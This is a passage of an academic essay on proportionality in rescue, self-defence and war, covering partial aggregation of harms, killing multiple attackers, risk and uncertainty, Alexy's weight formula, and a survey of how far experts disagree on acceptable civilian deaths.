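*S*(legs) > *S*(life)
*S*(fingers) > *S*(legs)
*S*(life) > *S*(fingers)

The first two lines imply that *S*(fingers) is greater than *S*(life), which contradicts the third. A program that gives each option a fixed score and picks the highest therefore cannot reproduce all three judgements, whatever scores it uses.

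If all three options are available at once, each loses to one of the others. Voorhoeve deals with this by testing each harm's relevance against the whole set of options. Because the rescuer could save a life, the fingers don't count, and he should save the legs. But if he could save only the legs or the fingers, he should save the fingers. Adding the chance to save a life therefore reverses the choice between legs and fingers, which looks irrational because he doesn't save the life in either case.

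Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that the new option changes what the rescuer owes to the dying person. It would be disrespectful to let her die to save fingers, but not to save legs. Voorhoeve adds that saving fingers while someone dies is a different option from saving fingers when no life is at stake, so the rescuer hasn't reversed anything. Tomlin finds these replies convincing, and notes that a utilitarian's choices can cycle too. Suppose the public would prefer a prize to go to A over B, and to B over C, but C would be desperately unhappy to lose to A in particular. A utilitarian could then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's solution to the cyclic pattern fails.

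Even if the replies succeed, they make the procedure more demanding. It can still score an option, but only relative to a complete list of the alternatives. A rescuer who overlooks the chance to save a life may therefore also choose wrongly between saving the legs and saving the fingers. Under the sum rule, overlooking an option does not change how the others compare.

Mann describes a case where testing relevance against the whole set of options seems to go wrong. A rescuer can prevent one death, 1,000 serious injuries, or 999 serious injuries plus a million headaches. On Voorhoeve's approach, the death makes the headaches irrelevant, so the rescuer should prevent the 1,000 injuries. But the injuries outweigh the death in either case, so the only remaining choice is between preventing one more injury and preventing a million headaches. Mann thinks the headaches should count in that comparison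 even though they don't count against the death, so she tests relevance separately for each pair of options. In a true cycle, no option beats all the others, so a pairwise approach needs another way to choose, and she argues that it can't rely only on which option wins each pair.

She also shows that the size of a claim can depend on the baseline, which was already a problem for measuring the benefits of a war. Suppose a rescuer can save one person's life or cure a million other people's headaches, but if he does neither, everyone dies. If claims are measured from the worst that could happen to each person, the million have claims against death, which are certainly relevant, so under the rule he should cure the headaches and let the one person die. Measuring each improvement from the next-worst outcome avoids this result but fails in other cases. If the rescuer could restore the dying person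 to any of a hundred levels of health, her claim would be divided into a hundred small ones, each no stronger than a claim against a headache, and the rule would again favour curing the headaches.

People who favour full aggregation would give up the intuition that no number of small harms outweighs a death. John Broome and Michael Huemer, as Mann reports, argue that such intuitions are unreliable. One reason to doubt them is that nobody can really picture a million headaches. Parfit adds that someone facing a day of agony would prefer it to a thousand days of minor pain, so it's hard to see why those thousand days couldn't be worse when different people have them. He still allows that there may be a duty to prevent the agony, because he thinks the urgency of someone's claim may not match the badness of the outcome. Larry Temkin is willing to consider the more radical possibility that A can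 be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

The sum rule is by far the easiest of the three to write into a procedure. People disagree about whether its implication about headaches is worse than a choice that depends on the other options, and arithmetic can't settle that disagreement.

### When each group suffers different harms

In the cases so far, everyone in a group faces the same harm. But a burst dam would drown some people, break others' legs and give a few a bad cold. Tomlin thinks such mixtures cause more trouble for partial aggregation than the cycle does, because Voorhoeve's fourth step is ambiguous. The "strongest competing claim" could mean the strongest claim anywhere in the choice or the strongest in the opposing group.

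In Tomlin's example of the problem, a lifeboat crew is heading for 100 people who face mild impairment rather than ten who face severe impairment. He assumes that the hundred outweigh the ten, that the ten would outweigh one death, and that mild impairment isn't relevant to death. The crew then learns that one more person, who is with the hundred, is dying. If relevance depends on the strongest claim in either group, the hundred mild impairments no longer count. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the crew should go to the ten instead, leaving the larger group and the dying person with it.

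Comparing each claim only with the opposing group avoids this, but Tomlin raises a different problem for that reading. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment only just outweigh one person who is dying. Now add one person facing mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion people facing mild impairment to the other side. The one person's claim counts because it is weighed against severe impairments, while the billion claims don't count because they are weighed against a death. That one claim could tip the balance in favour of the dying person's group. Tomlin fears that every version of the rule will either treat equal claims unequally, as here, or let an added claim count against its own group, as with the lifeboat.

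Joe Horton presses a similar dilemma. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, replies that partial aggregation can avoid results like the one with the billion. Hart concedes that it can't avoid a different oddity, in which two losing groups become the winner when one combines them, but he doesn't think this is devastating. The invented figures produce an example:

- One death against ten lost legs: prevent the ten lost legs.
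- Ten other lost legs against 1,000 lost fingers: prevent the fingers.
- Both choices at once, with the death and the ten other legs on one side: the fingers drop out, and the totals are 300 against 200, so prevent the death and the ten other lost legs.

A planner would need to know whether two choices count as one decision, because an army that assessed two strikes separately could reach the opposite verdict from one that assessed them together. Horton raises a related objection to partial aggregation, about several decisions in a row. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, defends partial aggregation by rejecting the principles about choices over time that the objection relies on. Mann (2026) develops the view further in a thesis.

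### How many attackers may one person kill?

These rules assume everyone at risk is equally innocent. Kauppinen's three robbers were not, and McMahan asks how many such attackers a victim may kill to save herself. He imagines a thousand murderers who come one after another to kill an innocent woman, who will survive only if she kills them all. He suspects most people would permit this. He then replaces the murderers with people who are responsible for the threat but not culpable, like the careful driver whose car veers towards a pedestrian. He finds it implausible that she may kill a thousand of these people, or even a hundred.

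The difference is hard to explain. On McMahan's account, narrow proportionality limits the harm to each individual, regardless of how many individuals there are. Frances Kamm accepts this result for wrongdoers. She holds that if many people are trying to paralyse you, killing them all can be proportionate if killing each one is. McMahan thinks her reasoning would apply equally to the careful drivers.

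Rodin adds up the harms at a later stage. Each attacker is liable, but a lesser-evil judgement counts the harm to all of them together. It discounts harm to liable people, and unless the discount is total, enough deaths will outweigh the victim's. McMahan objects that the attackers' responsibility has already been counted in making them liable, so it can't also reduce the weight of their deaths. In that case, the limit on how many attackers may be killed would be the same for murderers as for careful drivers. He also finds it incoherent that harms justified by liability could override their own justification. Rodin answers that liability only removes the objection that someone has a right not to be harmed. This seems a good answer if liability is simply the loss of a right, as Rodin thinks, but McMahan thinks it involves more than that.

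Another approach adds up the harm each person would suffer beyond what he is liable to. Suppose a careful driver is liable to a harm of 90, but the only way to stop him is to kill him, a harm of 100. The extra 10 would need a lesser-evil justification. Each additional driver adds another 10, while the benefit is still one life saved, so at some point the total becomes excessive. McMahan was tempted by this approach but now rejects it. If the driver would otherwise live another fifty years, the extra 10 is equivalent to five of those years, and McMahan thinks one may not take even five years from a bystander to save someone else's fifty. The approach would therefore forbid killing even the first driver, a conclusion very few people accept.

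McMahan's answer is a further test, which he calls proportionality in the aggregate. It takes account of both how responsible people are, as the narrow limit does, and how many there are, as the wide limit does. He thinks we can judge that killing a thousand barely responsible people to save one is excessive without first deciding whether each is liable. Otherwise the reasoning would be circular. On his view, nobody is liable to be killed for no benefit, and killing one driver does no good unless the other 999 die too. Each driver's liability would therefore depend on whether the woman may kill the others. The test has a strange consequence. If the woman kills all thousand drivers, she acts wrongly but wrongs none of them, whereas if she runs out of bullets after 999, she has wronged everyone she killed.

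McMahan relies on intuition and gives no formula. One possible formula would multiply each attacker's death by a fraction that reflects his responsibility. If the fraction for careful drivers were a twentieth, the victim could kill up to twenty of them. But any fraction above zero would also limit how many murderers she may kill, and a fraction of zero would mean that their deaths didn't count. Partial aggregation, which adds up only claims strong enough to be relevant to the competing claim, might do better, although McMahan doesn't propose it. If a murderer's guilt made his claim too weak to be relevant to the victim's, no number of murderers could outweigh her, while the stronger claims of the careful drivers would still add up.

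If there is a limit on how many attackers defenders may kill, an unjust aggressor in war could send so many conscripts, perhaps including child soldiers, that resisting them would be disproportionate. McMahan says defenders have to accept this, just as they must when an aggressor hides behind enough innocent people.

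## How likely the harm is: why expected harm does not settle the matter

The rescuers and defenders in the last section knew exactly what each act would do, but nobody defending herself in real life knows that. Alexander (2011) points out in *Self-Defense* that self-defence is pre-emptive, since it comes before the act it is meant to prevent. Yet almost nobody who writes about self-defence asks how probable that act has to be to justify defence.

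The dam operator accounts for probability in the natural way. She replaces the harm and the good with their expected amounts, then applies the same limit she would apply to known amounts. By this method, if she may cause one death as a side effect of preventing ten, she may also impose a 10% risk of one death to prevent one death for certain. *Subjective proportionality* (Tomlin, 2019) argues that this simple calculation is flawed and begins to develop a more sophisticated account.

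The calculation does get a good deal right. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, describes ten culpable attackers who are about to kill 100 innocent people. A third party can kill all ten, with a 99% chance of saving everyone. Or he can kill just one attacker in a way that is certain to save everyone but also kills two bystanders as a side effect. McMahan thinks he should kill the ten, although this is less reliable and leaves more people dead. Expected harm can give the same verdict if the attackers' deaths count for less. Let an innocent death have a weight of 1 and a culpable attacker's death a weight of *w*, and assume that all 100 victims die if the defence fails:

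- Killing ten attackers: 10*w* + 0.01 × 100 = 10*w* + 1
- Killing one attacker and two bystanders: *w* + 2

Killing the ten comes out better whenever *w* is below one ninth. But *w* can't be zero, because McMahan also thinks a victim should save herself by giving a bystander a painful bruise rather than by killing her attacker.

Judging whether a harm is necessary also requires probabilities. On the traditional view, a defender considers only the options most likely to succeed and compares the harm they would do. On McMahan's view, she should look for the best trade-off between the harm she prevents and the harm she causes, even if that means accepting a lower chance of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* gives an example in which killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance. Killing him then seems necessary,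 but perhaps not if breaking his arm had a 70% chance.

What expected totals leave out is how the possible harms and benefits go together. Consider two invented hostage rescues:

- Raid A is certain to save five hostages and kill one bystander.
- Raid B has an even chance of saving ten hostages without harming anyone else, and an even chance of saving nobody and killing two bystanders.

In expectation, each raid saves five lives and kills one person, so the two are equivalent under the simple proposal. But bystanders die in Raid B only in the half of cases where it prevents no harm. A lesser-evil justification depends on the act preventing a much greater harm, which Raid B doesn't do in those cases.

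A defender of the proposal can reply that the planner couldn't know which half she would get. If every death had to be matched by a benefit that actually occurred, no operation that might fail could be permissible. This seems right, but it shows only that Raid B *may* be justified, not that the two raids need the same number of expected rescues to justify them.

### Is a riskier killing a worse one?

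Expected harm also gives a death the same weight however likely it was. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, thinks this is a mistake. In his example, Allie, a demolition worker, is about to blow up a building to clear the site. In one version she sees and hears nothing moving inside, and puts the chance that anyone is there at 1%. In another she hears a voice that might be a television, and puts the chance at 80%. In both versions she blows up the building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside through no fault of his own.

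Most people would blame Allie more if she had heard the voice. Lazar makes the stronger claim that the killing itself would then be a graver wrong, even in light of all the facts, including Bruce's presence.

One of Lazar's arguments is about respect. If Allie goes ahead with the demolition when it has an 80% chance of killing an innocent person, she treats her profit as worth at least 80% as much as not killing that person. Avoiding the killing is therefore worth no more to her than 1.25 times the profit. If the chance is 1%, it follows only that avoiding the killing is worth no more to her than 100 times the profit. Lazar allows that even this might be disrespectful, but it's much less so.

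His other argument is about security, by which he means avoiding wrongful harm without relying on luck. If Allie goes ahead at an 80% risk, she shows that she would also go ahead at any lower risk, so Bruce's safety depends more on luck than if she had acted only at 1%.

Critics can answer that Lazar has shown only that Allie is more blameworthy, not that the killing is worse, since Bruce is equally dead. Lazar replies with an example in which Allie fires a revolver with 1,000 chambers at Bruce and he survives. Bruce surely has a greater complaint if she loaded 999 bullets than if she loaded one. Lazar sees no reason why his complaint would not also be greater if the shot had killed him.

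This is a good reply for the argument from respect, because the victim's complaint is separate from any judgement about Allie's blame. The argument from security is less convincing. Allie might put the risk at 1% but be willing to go ahead even at 80%. Lazar counts only the 1% against her action, because that is the only risk she committed herself to, though he is open to either answer. If Bruce was insecure because of the risks Allie was prepared to take, it seems odd to leave most of them out.

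If Lazar is right, a formula can't multiply a fixed score for a death by its probability, because the score depends on the probability. Suppose a wrongful killing scores 100, plus up to 50 more in proportion to the risk the killer knowingly took. Allie's killing would then score 100.5 at 1% and 140 at 80%, which become 1.005 and 112 when multiplied by the probabilities. Going ahead after hearing the voice, at 80%, is then about 111 times as bad in prospect as going ahead at 1%, whereas simple expected harm would make it 80 times as bad. The figures are invented, but any score that rises with the risk will raise the ratio above 80.

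Allie might also be unsure whether the person she will kill is liable. Lazar imagines that someone is shooting at a rally and that Allie sees a man on top of her building. In one version, the radio reports that the shots are coming from there, and when she looks through a telescope, the man seems to be aiming a rifle. She is 99% sure he is the sniper. In another version, she has neither the report nor a telescope, and is only 20% sure. In both, she blows up the building, and the man turns out to be Bruce, holding a camera with a long lens.

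Lazar thinks the wrongfulness of an act rises roughly in proportion to the probability that it will kill, but faster and faster with the probability that the target is innocent, at least when the harm is intended. This challenges the simple calculation of expected harm. If the sniper would otherwise kill forty more people, acting on a 20% suspicion saves eight lives in expectation and takes 0.8 innocent lives. A ratio of ten to one could easily pass as "substantially greater", and Allie would then be justified in deliberately killing a man who is four times as likely to be innocent as guilty. If wrongfulness rises steeply with the probability of innocence, the killing is harder to justify, though how much harder depends on how steep the rise is.

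### Whose probabilities count

Bruce knows that he is in the building, so from his point of view the explosion is certain to kill him. Allie's evidence might make his death 80% likely, and her belief might differ from her evidence. In Lazar's example of such a difference, Allie hears what any normal person would take for a human cry, but she sincerely believes that it is a bushbaby, a small primate whose scream sounds human, even though she is in central London and nowhere near the zoo.

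One can therefore ask whether an act is permissible given the facts, the evidence, or the agent's beliefs. The answers differ in three of Allie's cases. The answers in the table depend on the assumptions that being 99% sure is enough to justify killing the man on the roof, that being 20% sure is not, and that a demolition may go ahead at a 1% risk.

| Allie's situation | Given the facts | Given the evidence | Given her beliefs |
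|---|---|---|---|
| She is 99% sure that the man is the sniper, but he is a photographer | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| She is 20% sure that the man is the sniper, and he is | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| She takes a human cry for a bushbaby and puts the risk at 1% | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |

The facts matter to the photographer, who has done nothing to lose his right to life. But they can't guide Allie, because she might face a photographer one day and a sniper the next and be unable to tell them apart. When she had to act, she couldn't apply a rule that permitted her to act in only one of those cases.

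The evidence is a better guide, and it also affects which alternatives she has to consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a victim who could escape through a hidden trapdoor. If he has no evidence of the trapdoor, it can hardly make his use of force unnecessary.

A standard based on beliefs would let careless people off too easily. Lazar still uses Allie's beliefs, provided they are sincere and sane, to decide how gravely she has wronged Bruce, because he argues that only her actual beliefs reveal her attitude to a possible victim. If she really thought the cry came from a bushbaby, she was stupid, but she wasn't treating a human life as worthless. We can still say that she shouldn't have pressed the plunger. Under the law of war, whether an attack was permissible depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the evidence, so an absurd belief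 would be no defence.

Whether Allie is to blame doesn't depend only on whether the killing was permissible. If she kills the photographer after checking with a telescope, she violates the photographer's right to life, but it would be harsh to blame her. If she kills the real sniper when she thinks there is only a 20% chance that he is a sniper, she acts recklessly but violates nobody's right to life. Lazar is unsure whether the sniper could complain that she took that risk with him.

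Allie's evidence also doesn't remove the photographer's rights. If he saw what she was about to do and had no time to hold up the camera, he could presumably defend himself, even though she would be acting on excellent evidence. So each of them might be permitted to use force, given the evidence they have.

Sometimes the person who gets hurt is responsible for the misleading evidence. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a prankster points a realistic fake gun at a stranger and shouts "Time to die!" McMahan and the philosopher Helen Frowe hold that the prankster is liable to defensive harm, because he has culpably created a situation in which somebody must suffer. David Clark thinks the prankster isn't liable but loses the rights that usually go with not being liable, such as the right to complain, to fight back or to receive compensation. On either view, a procedure would have to take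 into account who caused the mistake as well as how likely it was.

### One large risk or many small ones

McMahan notes that a defence can fall short in two ways. It might have a 99% chance of averting a harm completely, or it might be certain to avert 99% of it. With 100 potential victims, the first could mean a 99% chance of saving everyone, and the second the certainty of saving 99. The expected number saved is 99 either way, but the first defence gives everyone a 1% risk of death, while the second leaves one person to die, and it may already be obvious who.

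The dam case has the same feature in a less extreme form. Opening the spillway gives each of the eight campers a 12.5% risk of death (0.25 × 0.5), and leaving it shut gives each of the forty villagers a 5% risk. Expected deaths are lower if the spillway is opened (one rather than two), but anyone who wants to keep the largest risk to any individual as small as possible will leave it shut.

Minimising the largest individual risk is an *ex ante* rule, because it depends on each person's prospects before the outcome is known. An *ex post* rule depends on what actually happens to people. The worst outcome for anyone at the dam is death, whichever act the operator chooses, so an ex post version of the largest-harm rule might be to minimise the chance that *somebody* dies. That chance is 5% if the spillway stays shut. It is about 25% if the spillway opens, because if the eight campers are there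 and each has an independent 50% chance of dying, at least one almost certainly will. Under this version, the operator should also keep the spillway shut, even though forty people die if the dam fails.

The two approaches can also conflict, as with a drug that cures a mild infection but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the patient, when a million patients want it. Ex ante, the drug is worth taking for each of them, and people take similar risks whenever they cross a busy road. Ex post, there is about a 63% chance that at least one patient will die so that the others are spared a mild illness, and on partial aggregation no number of mild illnesses outweighs a death. Most people would surely allow the drug, which favours judging ex ante.

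A different case favours judging ex post. A runaway machine will kill one visible worker unless someone diverts it into a hall of a thousand people, where it will kill five at random. The worker's risk is 100%, while each person in the hall would face a risk of 0.5%. Minimising the largest individual risk therefore means diverting the machine, although that kills five people instead of one.

Johann Frick defends ex ante reasoning about risk, and Michael Otsuka criticises it. Joe Horton argues that minimising the strongest individual complaint has unacceptable results whether one applies it ex ante or ex post.

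Part of the dispute is about identified and statistical victims. The worker by the machine is an identified victim, because everyone knows who will die if nobody acts. The five in the hall are statistical victims, because people know only how many there will be. An ex ante rule can give identified victims priority over more numerous statistical ones, because each statistical victim's risk looks small beforehand.

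But a person's risk depends on how much the decision-maker knows. Suppose the campsite belongs to a club with eighty members, and the operator knows that if anyone is there it will be eight of them, but not which eight. Each member's risk is now 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.25%, well below the villagers' 5%, so minimising the largest risk favours opening the spillway. If she looks at the booking list, the risk to each person named on it goes back up to 12.5%, and the rule favours leaving the spillway shut. The booking list doesn't change who would be in the tents or the expected number of deaths, which is still one, so there is something wrong with a rule whose verdict she can change by not looking at the list.

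Defenders of the ex ante view could distinguish real chance from ignorance. If the club were going to draw lots tomorrow for the eight places, every member really would have only a small chance of being there, and might accept it. But if the list already exists, the danger isn't spread over eighty people. This distinction is reasonable, but it may apply to more cases than its defenders want, because the villagers' 5% could also reflect ignorance if the dam already has a fatal crack that the engineers haven't found.

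Lazar runs into the same problem with Allie. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one person is in the building, and Bruce is one of ten people equally likely to be that person. The chance that Allie will kill Bruce in particular is only 8%. Lazar thinks that if she kills him, she wrongs him as much as if he were the only person who might have been inside, because she shows disrespect for an equal member of the moral community, whoever that turns out to be. He calls the question tricky and has no settled view. His intuition is persuasive, but it concerns how badly Allie has wronged someone she killed. It doesn't determine how the dam operator should divide risk between two groups when either choice may kill people.

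### When no reliable number exists

All the cases so far have given a probability, but real defenders usually have to choose without a precise one. Lazar and Graham (2021) follow decision theorists in using "uncertainty" for such choices and "risk" for choices where the probabilities are precise.

A range of estimates is sometimes enough to decide. Leaving the spillway shut leads to 40*p* expected deaths, where *p* is the chance that the dam fails, and opening it causes one. The totals are equal when *p* is 2.5%. If every engineer puts *p* between 4% and 10%, their disagreement makes no difference to someone who only wants to minimise expected deaths. But if the limit is that opening must prevent at least twice as many deaths as it causes, the threshold rises to 5%, which is within the engineers' range, so their disagreement matters. A stricter limit can therefore require better evidence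 even when the facts are the same.

If the range includes the break-even point, the operator needs a default. She could open the spillway unless the danger to the campers is clearly too great, or leave it shut unless the danger to the villagers clearly justifies opening it. People who think killing is worse than letting die will prefer to leave the spillway shut, but neither default follows from the probabilities.

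In the law of war, Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I treats a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools. These presumptions don't work like expected values. If ten men are in a building and each has a 70% chance of being a fighter, the expected number of civilians is three. If the presumption applied to the count of incidental harm, all ten would count as civilians.

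Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, think the law tolerates some doubt about targets. They agree that too much doubt rules out an attack, but argue that a ban on all attacks made in doubt would conflict with how states have always fought. In one of their examples, someone is digging a hole beside a road, perhaps to plant a bomb. In another, infrared sensors show a vehicle that might be military or civilian. They reject the idea that one fixed level of certainty is enough for every attack, and think attackers should assess the whole situation.

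They express their approach in mathematical formulae, treating targets, proportionality and precautions separately, to show how the variables in a targeting decision depend on one another. But they warn that using the formulae as mechanical calculations "would badly distort our intent", and they leave the reasonable commander to decide how much certainty is enough.

The proportionality rule has no presumption for doubtful cases. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, published by the American advocacy institute JINSA, interprets the rule as prohibiting an attack only if the attacker concludes that the incidental harm will be excessive. The legal scholar Adil Haque holds that an attack should not be made unless it is clearly proportionate. Suppose a commander expects between five and thirty civilian deaths, can't narrow the range, and thinks that more than twenty would be excessive.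 He may attack on JINSA's reading, because he hasn't concluded that the harm will be excessive, but not on Haque's view, because the attack isn't clearly proportionate.

JINSA stresses that "excessive" suggests harm much greater than the value of the attack, not just slightly greater. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how confident an attacker must be that the harm won't be excessive. A lawyer could accept that only a large imbalance is excessive and still require the commander to be confident that his attack won't cause one.

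The main argument for Haque's default is that civilians near a target shouldn't bear the risk created by what the attacker doesn't know. But it would also give armed groups a further reason to create doubt. Schmitt and Schauss describe groups that already fail to distinguish themselves from civilians and deliberately fight close to them. Holding fire can also lead to civilian deaths, if the target is a rocket crew about to fire on a town. The commander may then have no clear case for firing or for holding fire, and no time to look for one. When the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, he can hold fire and send another drone, so he loses much less by following Haque's default.

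## Comparing unlike harms and setting the limit: weights, formulas and disagreement among experts

Another drone might tell the commander how many people are near the warehouse, but it couldn't tell him how many of their deaths its destruction would justify. The dam case has the same gap in a simpler form, since it compares only deaths. The operator expects two deaths if the spillway stays shut and one if she opens it. Many people hold that causing a death is worse than allowing one, so let *w* be the number of allowed deaths that weigh as much as one caused death. Opening the spillway is then acceptable only if

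*w* × 1 ≤ 2

which means that *w* can be at most 2. Someone who sees no difference between causing and allowing a death sets *w* at 1 and opens the spillway. Someone who would cause one death only to prevent at least ten sets *w* at 10 and leaves it shut. The two of them can agree on the 5%, the 25% and everything else in the example.

Better information would change the threshold but not *w*. Suppose an inspection shows that the dam will certainly fail, and a ranger confirms that all eight campers are in their tents. The operator now expects forty deaths if she does nothing and four if she opens the spillway, so opening is acceptable if *w* is at most 10. The person who set *w* at 10 will now open it too, though she has learned nothing about whether 10 was the right figure. If the ranger had found the campsite empty, opening the spillway would have killed nobody, and *w* would have made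 no difference.

The operator could try to work out her own *w* from cases she feels sure about. If she is sure she would cause one death to prevent five, and sure she wouldn't cause one to prevent 1.2, her *w* is somewhere between 1.2 and 5. She still doesn't know what to do when the ratio is two to one.

Even if she settled on a *w* of 2, she would have to decide whether to use it as a weight or as a limit. Suppose she can also open the gate halfway, which would prevent 1.5 expected deaths and cause 0.6. Hurka uses a weight when he counts directly caused harms more heavily in his subtraction. If she does the same, opening the gate fully scores 2 − (2 × 1) = 0 and opening it halfway scores 1.5 − (2 × 0.6) = 0.3, so she should open it halfway. If she uses the 2 as a limit, she considers only acts that prevent at least twice as many deaths as they cause, and chooses the one with the largest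 unweighted difference between deaths prevented and deaths caused. Both openings meet the limit, and the difference is 1 for the full opening and 0.9 for the half opening, so she should open the gate fully.

People also disagree about whether all deaths on the same side of the comparison weigh the same. Provost and Wijenayake, in *Collateral kids*, argue that attackers must give incidental harm to a child a higher value than incidental harm to an adult. Germany's rules for automated cars forbid this use of age. Someone could defend both positions, perhaps by arguing that children in a war zone have a special legal status that children on a German street don't need, but counting the children would not settle whether to give them extra weight.

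### Harms with no common unit

Deaths can at least be counted in the same unit. The operator's real choice would also involve broken bones, houses and livestock, and the law of war requires commanders to compare deaths with military advantage. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit can measure both. Such values can still be compared, and the verdict need not be arbitrary. For example, people would put a friend's life ahead of the pleasure of a good lunch without hesitation, even though the two have no common unit.

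The philosopher Ruth Chang separates incommensurability from incomparability for this reason. She also argues that there are more ways to compare two things than most people assume. Suppose that opening the spillway would destroy a medieval chapel, and leaving it shut would break ten people's wrists. The operator may think that neither loss is worse. If the losses were equal, any small change would make one worse than the other, so she should favour opening the spillway once she learns that somebody has saved one of the chapel's benches. Many people would be no nearer to a decision after hearing this, so the losses don't seem to be equal.

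Chang argues that losing the chapel and breaking ten wrists are comparable, although neither is worse and they aren't equal. She calls them "on a par". Most people would accept one broken wrist to save the chapel, and would give up the chapel to prevent ten thousand. If the number of wrists rises one at a time, it would be strange for a single extra wrist to make two comparable losses incomparable. John Broome explains the hesitation to rank such losses by vagueness. On his view, "worse than" has no sharp boundary, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

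A formula that gives each loss a single score can't represent parity, because two scores are either equal or unequal, and equal scores would make the bench decisive. But a formula can use a range of weights. Suppose that reasonable values of *w* run from 1 to 10. An act that prevents at least ten deaths for each one it causes is acceptable on every weight in the range, and an act that prevents less than one is acceptable on none. Between those ratios, the answer depends on the weight, so the procedure would have to return no verdict. That would happen in the original dam case, where the ratio is two to one, but once the inspector and the ranger had reported, the verdict would be to open the spillway. Someone would still have to choose the 1 and the 10, but people may find it easier to agree on a range than on a single number.

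### Alexy's weight formula

Courts have long weighed unlike things when deciding whether a statute or government measure restricts a right too much. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, trace the method to nineteenth-century German law and describe the usual sequence. A court asks whether the measure has a legitimate goal, whether it helps to achieve that goal, and whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. The last question, which lawyers call balancing, is whether the benefit justifies the restriction of the right.

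The legal philosopher Robert Alexy has written the balancing step as a formula. Let 1 stand for the right that the measure restricts and 2 for the right or interest that it protects:

*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂)

*I*₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and *I*₂ is how important it is, in this case, to protect the other side. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). *A* is the abstract weight of each principle, apart from the facts of the case, and the two weights often cancel out. *R* is the reliability of the premises on each side, scored 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if not evidently false. The measure is disproportionate if *W* is above 1 and justified if it is below 1. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and in Alexy's view the original decision stands.

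One of Alexy's own examples is a case about the German satirical magazine *Titanic*. It had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks, and the magazine complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this violated its freedom of expression. On Alexy's reading, the court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression. It regarded the first insult as a moderate violation of the officer's personality rights at most, since the magazine had made similar jokes about many people, and the second as a serious one. If the abstract weights are equal and nobody doubts the facts, the formula gives:

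- "Born murderer": 4 / 2 = 2, so the award is disproportionate.
- "Cripple": 4 / 4 = 1, so the award stands.

These match the court's decision, but the court used no numbers, which is the basis of the usual objection. Somebody had to judge that "cripple" was a serious violation and "born murderer" a moderate one, and the division added nothing to those judgements. Jürgen Habermas made a broader version of this complaint before Alexy published the formula. He held that judges weigh rights against one another arbitrarily or by unreflective habit, because there are no rational standards for doing so.

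In a close case, the choice of scale can decide who wins, just as *w* does at the dam. In a variant of the case, the award is small, so it interferes only moderately with free expression, and the evidence that the insult seriously hurt the officer is only plausible. Alexy's scale gives 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1, and the award stands. If "serious" were worth 3 instead of 4, the result would be 2 / (3 × 1/2) ≈ 1.33, and the award would fall. Alexy's reason for doubling at each step is that a right resists interference more and more strongly as the interference gets worse. This supports a scale that rises faster than 1, 2, 3, but not 1, 2, 4 in particular.

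Alexy defends the use of a formula for balancing by comparing it to a valid form of argument, which doesn't supply the premises but shows which ones are needed and what follows from them. Lawyers can give reasons for or against the claim that an insult was a serious violation, for example by pointing to the contempt for disabled people that the word "cripple" expresses. If a court has called an interference serious and the opposing interest light, it can't then uphold the measure unless it finds a difference in the abstract weights or the evidence.

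Giovanni Sartor, a legal theorist who also works on computational models of legal reasoning, defends this discipline without relying on numbers. He argues that people can judge one quantity to be greater than another without measuring either, and that these judgements must still be consistent. If a measure is disproportionate, another measure that does more harm for the same benefit must be disproportionate too. The formula can therefore show that a judge is inconsistent, but two consistent judges may still use different weights.

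The formula would be little help to the dam operator. Deaths are serious on both sides, so it gives 4 / 4, and a three-step scale can't reflect the difference between forty villagers and eight campers. Alexy allows finer scales, but anyone who divided "serious" finely enough to separate the two groups would have to decide how many steps apart to place them.

### What experts answered

If training in the rule taught people where the limit lies, experts would give similar answers to the same case. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unreliable protection* with 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the US public.

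Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019), a Hebrew report on the experiment, includes the scenarios in full. Country B has invaded Country A without justification, and two weeks of fighting have killed many soldiers and civilians on both sides. In one scenario, A can attack the headquarters of B's general staff, which would have considerable strategic value. In the other, A can attack a fairly small airbase, and B has two more. Both targets are next to densely populated areas, and the chance to attack will probably be gone tomorrow. The researchers also told respondents that A could not achieve the same end with a less harmful attack, so that they would not confuse proportionality with necessity.

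Respondents who accepted the target as legitimate had four options. They could permit the attack only if no civilians would die, permit it at almost any cost in civilian lives, name a maximum number of deaths, or say that they couldn't give a reasoned answer. The academics and officers chose the two extremes less often than the public did, which suggests that they understood what the rule asks for. The numbers they named were far apart:

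| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: gap between 25th and 75th percentiles | Airbase: median | Airbase: gap between 25th and 75th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 450 | 50 | 85 |
| Officers | 50 | 183 | 50 | 80 |
| US public | 47.5 | 90 | 40 | 88 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of the academics who named a number said 50 or fewer, and a quarter said 500 or more. Even the 40th and 60th percentiles were 100 deaths apart, according to a summary in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*. Neither the academics' discipline nor the officers' combat experience explained the spread.

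Only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers named a number for the headquarters. The others may include the people most convinced that no number is right, in which case the table understates the disagreement.

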